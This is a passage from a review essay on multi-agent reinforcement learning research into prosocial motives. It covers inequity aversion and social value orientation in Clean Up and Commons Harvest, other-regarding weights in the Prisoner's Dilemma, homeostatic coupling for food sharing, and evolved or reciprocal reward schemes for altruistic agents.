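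| Inequity aversion, own model in reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5.3 | 744 | 3.2 |
| Social value orientation, own model in policy update | 4.7 | 1,205 | 83.7 | 213 | 24.4 |

The prosocial agents with access to true rewards harvested 1,530 apples in Clean Up, but the poorest agent got none. The richest ate about a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A prosocial agent gains when the others' average reward rises and isn't penalized for inequality, so this preference gives it no reason to avoid spending all its time cleaning while others eat.

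McKee and colleagues found a similar split in their version of Clean Up in 2020. Populations whose agents all had a target angle of 90° earned 564 points on average, compared with −10 for selfish populations. In the 90° populations, a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest did the work that made it possible. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939 points and divided them more evenly.

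Inequity-averse agents with their own reward models harvested 1,353 apples, about 12% fewer than the prosocial agents with true rewards. The 95% intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Each agent got about a fifth of the apples, and the poorest got 251. The cleaning was slightly less even, with the two poorest agents doing 51% of it instead of an equal share of 40%.

This fairness doesn't come from the reward model alone. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the same kind of model but put a prosocial preference in the reward, the group harvested 1,512 apples and the poorest agent again got nothing. With the prosocial preference in the policy update, the poorest agent did better, but the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning. The agents can estimate one another's rewards in all of these cases, but how they divide the work depends on how they use the estimates.

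It is harder to say whether inequity-averse agents do better with their own reward models than with true rewards. With five agents, those using their own models harvested 1,353 apples and those using true rewards harvested 964, but only the agents with their own models had the look-ahead. Without it, their harvest was about half as large, which would put them behind the agents with true rewards. With seven agents, those using their own models harvested 1,069 apples without the look-ahead, compared with 345 for those using true rewards. With three agents, true rewards produced more apples, 820 compared with 664. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards can make differences between agents seem too sharp, especially in large groups, but they haven't tested this explanation separately.

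Group size also limits the policy-update method, because averaging over the other agents dilutes the effect of an action on any one of them. In Escape Room with ten agents, prosocial agents earned 31 points using their own reward models, compared with the optimal 45 using true rewards. With twelve agents, those using their own models earned nothing.

### Taking turns at the lever

Even when a group reaches the optimum in Escape Room, three of its five agents lose a point, and in these experiments the same three lost it in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running average of every agent's estimated return over past episodes. An agent's own gains count for less if its average is higher than the others'.

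With the ledger, five inequity-averse agents shared the burden of pulling the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27 points per episode, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13. The agents had become willing to take turns but had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time.

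In a further test with prosocial agents, Mohamed and colleagues replaced the private ledgers with a single ledger of true returns. This made little difference, so better information about which agents had been giving up reward did not solve the coordination problem.

### Where true rewards produce more

In Commons Harvest, prosocial agents that used their own reward models in the policy update harvested 416 apples, almost twice as many as agents with no social preference. They also ate their apples later, at step 195 on average instead of step 46, which is a sign of restraint. Agents that used the true rewards harvested more: 657 apples with the prosocial preference and 744 with social value orientation.

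Mohamed and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the reward model. In this game, the model relies on image features that the network learned for choosing actions, and these features may not work well for recognizing rewards. The 50-point beam penalty also dominates the model's training. The agent can therefore misjudge others' rewards even though all the agents value the same events.

The additional apples mostly didn't benefit the group. Among the prosocial agents with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, while the poorest got less than one. The poorest agent was better off with no social preference, although the total was then much smaller.

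A control condition also makes the improvement harder to interpret. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with a term that only rescaled their own reward and used no information about the others. These agents harvested 302 apples, and the poorest got 31. Rescaling alone can therefore account for some of the increase over ordinary agents. The prosocial agents harvested more, 416 apples, but the 95% intervals overlap.

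Some preferences led to much worse results than selfishness. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged −1,935 points, which is possible only if they repeatedly fired at one another. The interval around this average is ±4,576, so the runs must have differed greatly. Agents with their own reward models also did badly when the prosocial preference was in the reward and they had no look-ahead. They averaged −1,604, and their results also varied widely.

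### Seeing only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that could see only the 15 × 15 grid of squares around them. An agent still received the others' observations during training, but these could now show parts of the map it had never seen from the same place.

Prosocial agents that used their own reward models in the policy update continued to cooperate. They harvested about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, or 1,725 when their networks had a memory of earlier steps. The inequity-averse agents that had shared well under the full view now harvested nothing without memory and about 400 apples with it.

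The reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, so the agents could tell what had just happened to someone else. The problem was the look-ahead. Without it, inequity-averse agents with no memory harvested 111 apples instead of none. In another test, agents with true rewards harvested 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it.

The critic had learned to value the agent's own surroundings, so it could badly misjudge the view from a place the agent rarely visited. For example, an agent that always stays in the orchard has little basis for estimating how well another agent will do beside the river. Inequity-averse agents then respond to inequalities that may not exist. When the estimates are used in the policy update, these errors add noise to the credit assigned to each action, but the agents still cooperated.

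The policy-update method had its own limit in Commons Harvest. When Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with memory for twice as long, the prosocial agents with true rewards kept improving, while those using their own reward models barely changed. In one setting with true rewards, the poorest agent also ended up better off than under any method that used an agent's own reward model.

### When an apple is worth more to someone else

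To test what happens when agents have different values, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the other three. An agent that uses its own reward model to estimate another's reward can then make a projection error. The three agents that value apples at 1 point underestimate how much the other two gain from them, and those two overestimate how much the three gain.

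The methods based on the agent's own model still divided rewards more evenly than those using true rewards. The poorest agent received 101 points instead of 1 with the prosocial preference, 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion, and 121 instead of 16 with social value orientation. Group totals were similar.

This doesn't show that projection error is harmless, because agents with access to the true rewards did not use the difference in value to decide who should eat more. Under every method, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. The agents that couldn't see the difference therefore lost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues say that a real test would need a preference that responds to the difference when it is visible, such as inequity aversion with true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead.

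Inequity-averse agents that make this error try to equalize apples, even if one agent gets twice as much reward from each. Each agent applies its own value to everyone's apples, so two agents that have eaten the same number at the same times both conclude that they are equally well off. If they used true rewards, an agent that values apples at 2 would be level with agents that value them at 1 after eating half as many.

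Which division is fairer is a separate question. Demir and colleagues propose comparing agents after scaling each one's rewards to its own range. Doubling the value of every apple to an agent would then not change the comparison, so in this case their correction would omit the same fact as the agent's own model.

The test also leaves out the harder case where agents earn rewards from different events. In the earlier example of the two rooms, the helper earns nothing from blue tokens, so its reward model would predict no reward for the neighbour when it reaches one. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that a model of one's own reward cannot capture such differences, and suggest that an agent could start with that model and correct it by observing what the others do.

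## Whether predicting others is enough to produce helping

In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, every agent that used estimates of other agents' rewards also had a social preference that gave those rewards some weight. Researchers can't tell from such experiments what effect the estimates would have on their own. To find out, they have to remove the social preference while keeping the agent's ability to estimate others' rewards.

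### The missing premise

The argument that understanding leads to helping can be put in three steps:

1. I can tell what state you are in.
2. I can tell that this state is bad for you.
3. Therefore I want to improve it.

The first two steps are about what I believe, but the third is about what I want, so the argument needs a further premise that I want whatever is bad for you to stop. A torturer accepts the first two steps, and relies on them to hurt people, without having that desire.

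Imagining myself in your position doesn't by itself give me a motive to help you. I use my own aversions to judge your position, and an aversion is already a kind of motive, but my aversion to being stuck in a vat only gives me a reason to stay out of vats myself. Without the empathy term, Tong and colleagues' agents never freed a person whose vat was beside their route.

An artificial agent's estimate of someone's state can affect its behavior in two ways. The designer can make the estimate part of what the agent maximizes, as Tong and colleagues did. Or the estimate can help the agent pursue a goal it already has, as when a shopkeeper notices that a customer is shivering and sells him a coat, which helps the customer only because the shopkeeper had coats to sell.

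### Prediction with and without concern

Albarracin and colleagues varied prediction and concern separately in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, where the cost is

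total cost = (1 − λ) × own expected cost + λ × partner's expected cost

and λ is the other-regarding weight, which is 0 for a selfish agent.

The framework is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to minimize expected free energy. In this game, that reduces to the negative of the expected payoff. All the agents predict what their partner will do, but some also learn about the partner as they play, inferring from its past moves how inclined it is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistent it is and how much weight it gives to others. These learning agents get a small bonus for actions likely to reveal the partner's λ.

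In their main comparison, Albarracin and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, with 25 runs of 100 rounds for each pairing. Two selfish agents that didn't learn about each other both defected in every round. Two selfish agents that did learn both defected in 96% of rounds, and their rate of mutual cooperation was still zero. When the researchers kept the learning and raised λ to 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

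This separates the two components cleanly, but the zero was certain in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that looks only one round ahead gets more points by defecting whatever its partner does, so a selfish agent has no use for a prediction. The result illustrates the missing premise well, but it can't show that understanding is useless to selfish agents in general.

You also can't tell from an agent's behavior in this game whether it is indifferent or malicious. Albarracin and colleagues gave some agents a negative weight on their partner's payoff, and those agents defected together in every round, almost exactly as merely selfish agents did.

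### How much concern is enough

The amount of concern an agent needs follows from the payoffs. If it expects its partner to cooperate, then cooperating instead of defecting costs it 2 points (3 instead of 5) and gives the partner 3 more. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating costs it only 1 point and gives the partner 4 more. With q as the probability that the partner cooperates, and both sides weighted by λ, this comes to

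advantage of cooperating = 5λ − 1 − q

The agent is indifferent when λ equals (1 + q)/5, which is 0.2 if it is sure the partner will defect and 0.4 if it is sure the partner will cooperate. An agent with some concern for its partner is more willing to cooperate when it expects the partner to defect, because the sacrifice is smaller and the benefit larger. When λ is 0, the advantage of cooperating is between −1 and −2 for every prediction.

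The agents cooperate with a probability that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the advantage of cooperating grows, so mutual cooperation rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping. For two identical agents that don't learn, Albarracin and colleagues calculate an indifference point of λ = 0.420. Mutual cooperation is most sensitive to λ at a slightly higher value, 0.451, where each agent cooperates with a probability of two thirds and both cooperate in about 44% of rounds.

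The same rule helps explain what better prediction adds. When the partner's λ was fixed at 0.7, learning about it had the largest effect on agents with a λ of 0.4, whose rate of mutual cooperation rose from 46.9% to 52.8%. Albarracin and colleagues call such gains modest. But the gains were much larger when both agents had the same λ, at 18 percentage points for a λ of 0.3 and about 25 for a λ of 0.4. The table compares these simulation results with what the rule gives under two assumptions about what each agent expects.

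| λ of both agents | Simulated, no learning | Rule, if each is sure the other will cooperate | Simulated, with learning | Rule, if each knows how often the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 19.5% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 25% | 53.0% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 78% | 82.9% | 83% |

The fit suggests that agents without learning expected too much cooperation. Those that learned found that their partners often defected, which made them more willing to cooperate. A partner with λ at 0.7 nearly always cooperates, so there was little to learn about it and learning made little difference. The bonus for revealing actions may also have contributed, but Albarracin and colleagues haven't tested its effect separately.

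Two of the paper's results seem to contradict each other. For a non-learning agent with λ = 0.2 and a partner with λ = 0.7, one analysis gives mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds and another gives 1.8%. The two analyses probably used different fixed predictions, because the rule gives about 50% if the agent expects its partner to defect and 1.8% if it expects cooperation. The amount of concern an agent needs to cooperate therefore depends heavily on what it expects its partner to do. Prediction makes no difference to a selfish agent, but it matters more to a moderately caring one than the paper's summary implies.

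### Looking more than one round ahead

Prediction is useful to a selfish agent if its behaviour now affects how its partner treats it later. The clearest case is playing against tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats whatever the other player did in the previous round. Albarracin and colleagues paired tit-for-tat with agents whose λ was 0.3. Agents that considered only the current round cooperated 47.0% of the time, while those that planned two rounds ahead cooperated 94.7%. The planners also earned more, 2.93 points a round compared with 2.37.

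These agents had some concern for their partner, but the payoffs show that a planner wouldn't need any to cooperate. Suppose a selfish agent has worked out that its partner plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. If the agent defects in both of the next two rounds, it gets 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. If it cooperates first and then defects, it gets 3 and then 5, for a total of 8. It therefore cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round, but when that round comes, it makes the same calculation and cooperates again. Albarracin and colleagues didn't run this test with λ at 0, but the arithmetic suggests that prediction and planning would be enough to make a selfish agent cooperate indefinitely.

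Foresight reduced cooperation instead of increasing it when the partner didn't reciprocate. When both agents had a λ of 0.4, having one of them plan three rounds ahead lowered mutual cooperation from 52.9% to 46.1%. The partners hardly responded to what the planner had just done, so cooperating now gained the planner almost nothing later. Planning also didn't change the λ needed for 80% mutual cooperation, which stayed at 0.5.

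An agent that predicts others can learn to cooperate without caring about them, as long as cooperation benefits the agent. But this gives it no reason to help people who can't return the favour, and they are often the ones who most need help. For example, a child trapped in a vat can't do anything for the agent in return, so an agent that looks a hundred rounds ahead has no more reason to free the child than one that looks a single round ahead.

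### Caring for a partner that doesn't care back

Concern for others lowers an agent's own score when it isn't reciprocated. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ at 0.6 with a selfish one, the caring agent kept cooperating while the other defected, and it fell behind by 4.99 points a round. That gap overstates the caring agent's own loss, which was roughly 1 point a round, since it scored about 0 and would have scored 1 if it had defected too. Its partner scored about 5, roughly 4 more than if both had defected.

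In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but kept cooperating, so better prediction didn't protect it from exploitation. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probability forecasts, was 0.001, where 0 is perfect. Under the formula, an agent with λ at 0.6 sees an advantage of 2 in cooperating with a partner certain to defect, compared with 1 for a partner certain to cooperate, so predicting exploitation makes it cooperate more steadily. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how the partner behaves, but they haven't built this.

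They also warn that an agent that predicts others well but doesn't care about them can exploit agents that do care. This is plausible, but their game doesn't demonstrate it. Defection was the best move for both selfish agents, so the one that learned about its partner gained exactly as large a lead as the one that didn't. An experiment could show that understanding helps an exploiter only if the best move depended on what the other agent knows or intends.

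### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Albarracin and colleagues set λ themselves in their Prisoner's Dilemma agents, and they acknowledge that their model can't explain where concern comes from. One proposal is that concern grows out of an agent's need to look after itself. Living things keep their internal state, such as temperature or energy, within a range they can survive, which biologists call homeostasis. An agent that did the same might come to help others if their distress disturbed its own internal state.

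Yoshida and Man (2024) tested whether predicting others is enough to produce helping in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. Their agents have an energy level to maintain. An agent's drive grows as its energy moves further from a target, and the agent earns a reward for reducing that drive. The first environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none and cannot get any itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of turning low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends when either agent has been low for ten steps in a row.

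Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, with 20 training runs for each:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes, at half weight | Passes often, without regard to need |
| Full | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Passes mainly when the partner is low |

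Sight alone had no effect because an uncoupled possessor that passes its food takes a risk and gets nothing in return, even when it can see that its partner is starving. In the later paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If the possessor eats, its energy is certain to be high at the next step. If it passes the food, its energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. For a coupled possessor, feeding a partner with low energy removes half the difference between the two drive levels, or about 1.47, which easily outweighs the risk.

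Seeing the partner's need was still useful once the possessor had a reason to respond to it. In the affective condition, the possessor couldn't tell when its partner was hungry, so it kept the partner oversupplied. In the full condition, it could give food when the partner needed it.

The same pattern held in two larger environments. In the first, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner confined at the far end. In the second, both agents moved freely, and an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until its partner fed it. Agents that saw their partner's energy level but weren't coupled to it didn't learn to help in either environment.

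Yoshida and Man's "affective empathy" is a weight on another's welfare, though the name suggests something richer. The possessor's total drive is its own drive plus half of its partner's. Dividing by 1.5 gives Albarracin and colleagues' objective with λ at one third. Yoshida and Man describe the sharing as emerging from coupled homeostasis, and in a sense it does, since they didn't reward the act of passing food. However, they built in the concern for the partner by writing the coupling into the drive.

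Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same dependence in a different kind of agent. Its planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state, with no reward for the partner's welfare, so the partner's distress matters only when it is coupled to that state. Giving the agent access to the partner's state without this coupling did not change its behaviour. With the coupling, the agent fetched food and gave it to its partner. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched the coupling off or shuffled the partner's signal, but not after a sham intervention.

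Coupling was not always enough, however. In a one-step version of the task, the agent switched from eating to passing only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. In the longer task, agents that used up energy faster didn't reliably save their partners even with coupling. Sanyal declines to call any of this empathy or altruism. An agent that helps because another's distress upsets its own balance resembles a person who helps to relieve personal distress, and shutting out the distress would serve the agent just as well.

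*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a different motive, aversion to guilt. Its agents hold beliefs about what others think of their actions, and their reward includes a penalty for guilt based on those beliefs. The beliefs let an agent work out when an action warrants guilt, but the agent has a reason to avoid that action only because of the penalty.

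### Reading need from an expression

The coupled possessors had direct access to their partner's energy level, which no animal has. The last experiment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* replaces this access with a form of perspective-taking. Each agent displays an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from the agent's energy level. The possessor trains a second network, the decoder, to infer its own energy level from its own expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression and treats the output as the partner's energy level.

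The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. In the full and cognitive conditions here, the possessor receives the decoded energy level as an observation. In the affective condition, the decoded level affects only the possessor's drive.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
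| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in the corridor uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy falls 1 unit below its target. An agent that starts at its target and never eats would therefore last about 333 steps. The cognitive possessor's partner survived for about that long, so the possessor gave it essentially no help, even though it had learned to recognize its partner's need.

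The untrained decoder's output was an arbitrary function of the partner's expression, yet coupled possessors that relied on it kept their partners alive several times longer than uncoupled possessors with a good decoder. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and can't fully explain it. It didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing task, and they suspect it is related to energy being continuous in the corridor. The decoder's output may still change when the partner eats, which could be enough for the possessor to learn that feeding the partner has an effect. In this environment, at least, coupling helped the partner far more than a good decoder did, though training the decoder still more than doubled survival in the full condition.

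The inference is easier in this experiment than it would usually be, because both agents produce their expressions with the same network. A decoder that works for the possessor must therefore also work for its partner. If the partner smiled when it was hungry, the possessor would interpret the smile as if it were its own and feed the partner at the wrong times.

### Understanding that serves other goals

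An agent can learn to take another's perspective solely because doing so increases its own reward. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) bases its task on experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee got more food when some of it was out of a dominant animal's sight. In the simulation, a subordinate agent gains 1,000 points if it eats food that a dominant agent can't see, and loses 1,000 if the dominant can see it. The loss represents the punishment a real subordinate could expect. To decide whether to approach, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the food's location.

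The best agents, which saw and moved relative to their own position, took the food in 93.4% of the cases where it was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it wasn't. They had learned to use what the dominant agent could see to eat food that it couldn't see. An agent could use the same information to show the dominant agent where the hidden food was, but these agents weren't rewarded for doing so.

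Labash and colleagues caution that their agent probably didn't reconstruct the dominant's view, and may have learned only which arrangements of position and direction lead to punishment. It also trained for 20 million steps on one task, whereas chimpanzees solve theirs without training on it. The result is good evidence that a reward for taking food can produce a simple sensitivity to what others see, but weaker evidence about a fuller theory of mind.

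A reward for understanding others might seem more likely to favour them. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) gave agents an intrinsic reward for accurately predicting what other agents believe. They tested it in a deception game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. A team of agents knows which one, and an adversary has to work it out by watching them. The team does better when one of its members is near the target and the adversary is far from it.

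The table gives the average reward per episode over five runs. In all three cases, the agents on both sides form their own beliefs about the target.

| Who also earns a reward for predicting others' beliefs | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the extra reward did better, and the other side did worse. Team members that received it sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, while an adversary that received it moved more decisively. One would expect this if belief prediction is a general-purpose skill that agents use for whatever their task rewards. The results come from a single simple environment, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. But they show, as the Prisoner's Dilemma did not, that modelling an opponent can make an agent better at defeating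 it. The recipe game of Raileanu and colleagues also shows this.

### When a wish for interaction leads to cooperation

The main evidence that helping does not require a separate concern for others comes from *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025). Its agents have no term for anyone else's welfare, yet one helps another without any task reward for doing so.

The setting is the perceptual crossing paradigm, which psychologists devised to study how people recognize each other through minimal contact. Two agents move along a line whose ends join. An agent feels the same signal when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a set distance, so it can identify the other agent only by how that agent responds. Both agents feel the signal when they meet, but when one crosses the other's shadow, only the crossing agent feels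 it.

Fernando and colleagues first gave the agents a curiosity reward to represent a drive to understand. An agent received this reward when it was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. These agents showed no overall preference for each other, because objects and shadows could also surprise them.

The researchers then tried rewards representing a drive to be understood. One version rewards an agent for imitating the other and for being imitated. Another, called influence and impressionability, is based on mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. An agent earns this reward when its actions become more closely related to what it senses afterwards, and when what it senses becomes more closely related to its next actions. A fixed object can't provide either reward because it doesn't respond. With both versions, the agents spent most of their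 contact time with each other.

In the cooperation task, the first agent receives a private signal about which half of the line the second agent should be in. The first agent gains 1 point for every step the second spends in the correct half and loses 1 for every step it spends in the other. The second agent earns no points in either half. It didn't cooperate when both agents had only these task rewards, but it went to the correct half when both also had the influence and impressionability reward.

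This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent will help only if someone has put the other's welfare into its objective. The second agent's objective has no such term, and the agent doesn't estimate how the first is doing. The example also shows that a general motive can lead to helping. Fernando and colleagues designed the reward to draw agents into interaction, and the agents cooperated without any change to it. Something similar may explain much of human cooperation, since people do many things for others because they enjoy doing things together.

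The work by Fernando and colleagues doesn't support the argument that understanding others leads to caring about them, however. A curiosity reward, which rewards only understanding, did not make agents prefer each other's company, and the researchers didn't try it on the cooperation task. A reward for responsive interaction did work, but the designers supplied that motive too. When they removed the reward for being influenced and kept only the reward for influencing, the agents still sought each other out in the basic setting. However, the first agent had more trouble guiding the second, which had helped because it was rewarded for being influenced.

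Fernando and colleagues describe the first agent as learning to guide or manipulate the second by rewarding it with interaction. In effect, the first agent gives attention in return for help. The second agent has no task reward to give up, and it gains the interaction it seeks. Under the definition of altruistic behaviour that requires giving something up without compensation, this is closer to a fair exchange. The same mechanism would let the first agent lead the second somewhere harmful, as long as the interaction was rewarding enough.

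A harder version of the task would separate the two motives by preventing the agents from meeting in the correct half of the line. The second agent could then help only by giving up interaction, and its reward would favour staying with the first agent in the wrong half.

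## Who sets the weight on others' welfare

Most of the agents described so far help because their objective gives some weight to another's welfare, and in nearly every case the researchers chose that weight. It could also come from selection, where motives that lead to good results spread through a population, or the agent could adjust it based on how each partner behaves.

A fixed weight on others' welfare leaves an agent open to exploitation. For example, the caring agent that Albarracin and colleagues built kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. A weight that depends on the partner's behaviour protects the agent better, but the agent may then not help someone who can do nothing for it.

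### A weight fixed in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how large a fixed weight has to be. Seven agents played Commons Harvest and Clean Up under a contract in which each keeps a share s of its reward and the other six split the rest:

reward after sharing = s × own reward + (1 − s)/6 × total reward of the others

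Agents that had already learned to act selfishly then trained with smaller and smaller values of s. In Commons Harvest, the group's total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, where an agent gives each of the others 40% of the weight it gives itself. More sharing brought no further gain. In Clean Up, the total was highest at s = 0.25, where each of the others gets 50% of that weight. Giving each of the others only a third was too little to reach the best total in either game.

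These figures don't apply to other situations. In a third game, sharing made the group slightly worse off, because what was good for the group was already good for the individual. In the first two games, agents that hadn't yet learned to be selfish cooperated at a somewhat larger s.

The formula is also the same whether an agent cares about others' rewards or receives a share of them. One agent in Clean Up learned to clean full-time, eating no apples but receiving a share of everyone else's. If it had cared about the others' apples instead of receiving some of them, it would have learned from the same reward values.

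A designer can also fix a rule that gives different partners different weights. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a string of "genes" and weight another's payoff by h, the proportion of genes the two share. If helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, the agent gains overall when h × b is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives.

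Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, and the agents' behaviour matched the rule. Without the weights, they all defected. The agents don't have to form teams. An agent with the genes 000111 shares half of them with 000000 and half with 111111, so it can cooperate with both, even though those two share no genes and defect against each other.

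Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. This weight can be greater than 1, so a robot may count another's progress for more than its own. When two simulated robots have to swap places, the one with the less important task backs away and takes the longer detour. They assume that someone supplies the importance values.

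All these weights produce intrinsic motivation in the technical sense, because the agent computes the extra reward itself. Motivation counts as intrinsic in this sense regardless of who wrote the formula. The word "autonomous" in Tong and colleagues' title is accurate only in a limited way. Nobody tells their agent to free a particular person, but the agent can't change how much weight it gives to others' welfare.

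### Motives that evolve

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let selection shape the motive. Their agents play Clean Up and a harvesting game in groups of five, which a program draws from a population of 50. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a small reward network, which converts information about all five players' rewards into an extra reward:

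total reward = own task reward + output of the reward network

The reward network has 14 adjustable numbers rather than a single weight, so it can reward an agent for another player's success in some circumstances and penalize the agent for it in others.

While an agent is learning, its reward network stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase the total reward. The reward networks change much more slowly, through selection. The program waits at least 4 million steps before evaluating a reward network, then replaces low-scoring networks with slightly altered copies of high-scoring ones. The score counts only task reward, so a network can't raise its score just by giving its agent large bonuses.

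Evolution, the slower process, can find benefits that learning misses, such as the apples that grow some time after an agent cleans the river. This is because selection uses the return from whole episodes, which includes these delayed benefits. An evolved reward network can then reward the agent immediately for behaviour that helps later.

This isn't enough to produce cooperation. Suppose an agent loses 4 apples by cleaning, and its cleaning gives 2 extra apples to each of the five players, including itself. If all five clean, each gains 6. But in a mixed group, a cleaner always ends up with 4 fewer apples than a player who doesn't clean. If selection compares individuals from mixed groups, it removes the motive to clean, even though everyone would be better off if they all had it.

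Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this. In assortative matchmaking, the program ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those with similar ranks, so cleaners mostly play with other cleaners. In the second, groups form at random, but all five players in an episode use the same reward network. Selection of each policy network still depends on its own agent's return, but selection of the reward network depends on the whole group's return.

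With no reward network, the group's total was about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in the harvesting game, which is what players get if they all pick apples as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own reward network made no difference in Clean Up when groups formed at random, and helped only moderately in the harvesting game. Matchmaking without reward networks made no difference either. Agents did well with both matchmaking and their own reward networks, and about as well with shared reward networks in random groups. These results matched those of the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand.

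Agents evolved different motives in the two games. In Clean Up, the evolved network mostly rewarded agents when other players received rewards. In the harvesting game, the network's two internal units had large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think may have kept players from taking too many apples. Agents did worse when the network used other players' expected future rewards instead of their recent ones, probably because the agents first had to learn to estimate future rewards well.

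Like the agents of Hughes and colleagues, these received the others' true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test perspective-taking.

The word "intrinsic" fits evolved preferences better than a fixed weight, because nobody wrote the evolved preferences. But the researchers still decided what counted as success. They either scored shared reward networks by the group's total reward or used a matchmaker that had data on how much each agent had cleaned. Mohamed and colleagues also chose their settings by the group's total reward, so the two approaches differ mainly in whether a person or an evolutionary algorithm does the search.

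*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses no score. Up to 2,500 agents live on a large grid, where they eat plants, lose energy and die when it runs out. An agent with enough energy can produce offspring, which inherit its neural network with small random changes. Agents don't learn during their lives. They can give a neighbour one plant's worth of energy, and can see which other agents are infants and which are their own offspring.

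Parents evolved to feed their young, and did so more often and more selectively in worlds where feeding extended an infant's life more. Differences in this benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding. The link weakened when parents couldn't recognize their offspring and weakened more when infants were born at random places on the grid, so staying near relatives mattered more than recognizing them.

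This is the clearest case in which nobody chose a weight on others' welfare, but the agents don't have such a weight. Their networks map observations directly to actions, with no reward in between, so selection has produced helping without intrinsic reward as it is usually defined.

### Gifts that follow a partner's help

The third approach is to adjust the weight for each partner. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes LASE, a method in which agents give part of their reward to partners that have helped them.

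A LASE agent first estimates what each partner was likely to do. One network converts the agent's own view of the game into an estimate of the partner's view, and a second predicts what the agent would do with that view if it pursued only its own reward. Training adjusts the estimated view until the prediction matches the partner's actual behaviour. EMOTE's altered scenes work in a similar way, but EMOTE uses them to estimate how well off the partner is, while LASE uses the estimated view to predict the partner's actions.

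The agent then asks how much better the partner's action was for it than the action it expected. For agent i and partner j in a group of N:

gift share = (Q after j's actual action − average Q over j's possible actions) / ((N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q))

Here, Q is agent i's own expected return. The average weights each of j's possible actions by its predicted probability, and the other agents' actions stay the same. If the result is negative, the agent sets it to zero.

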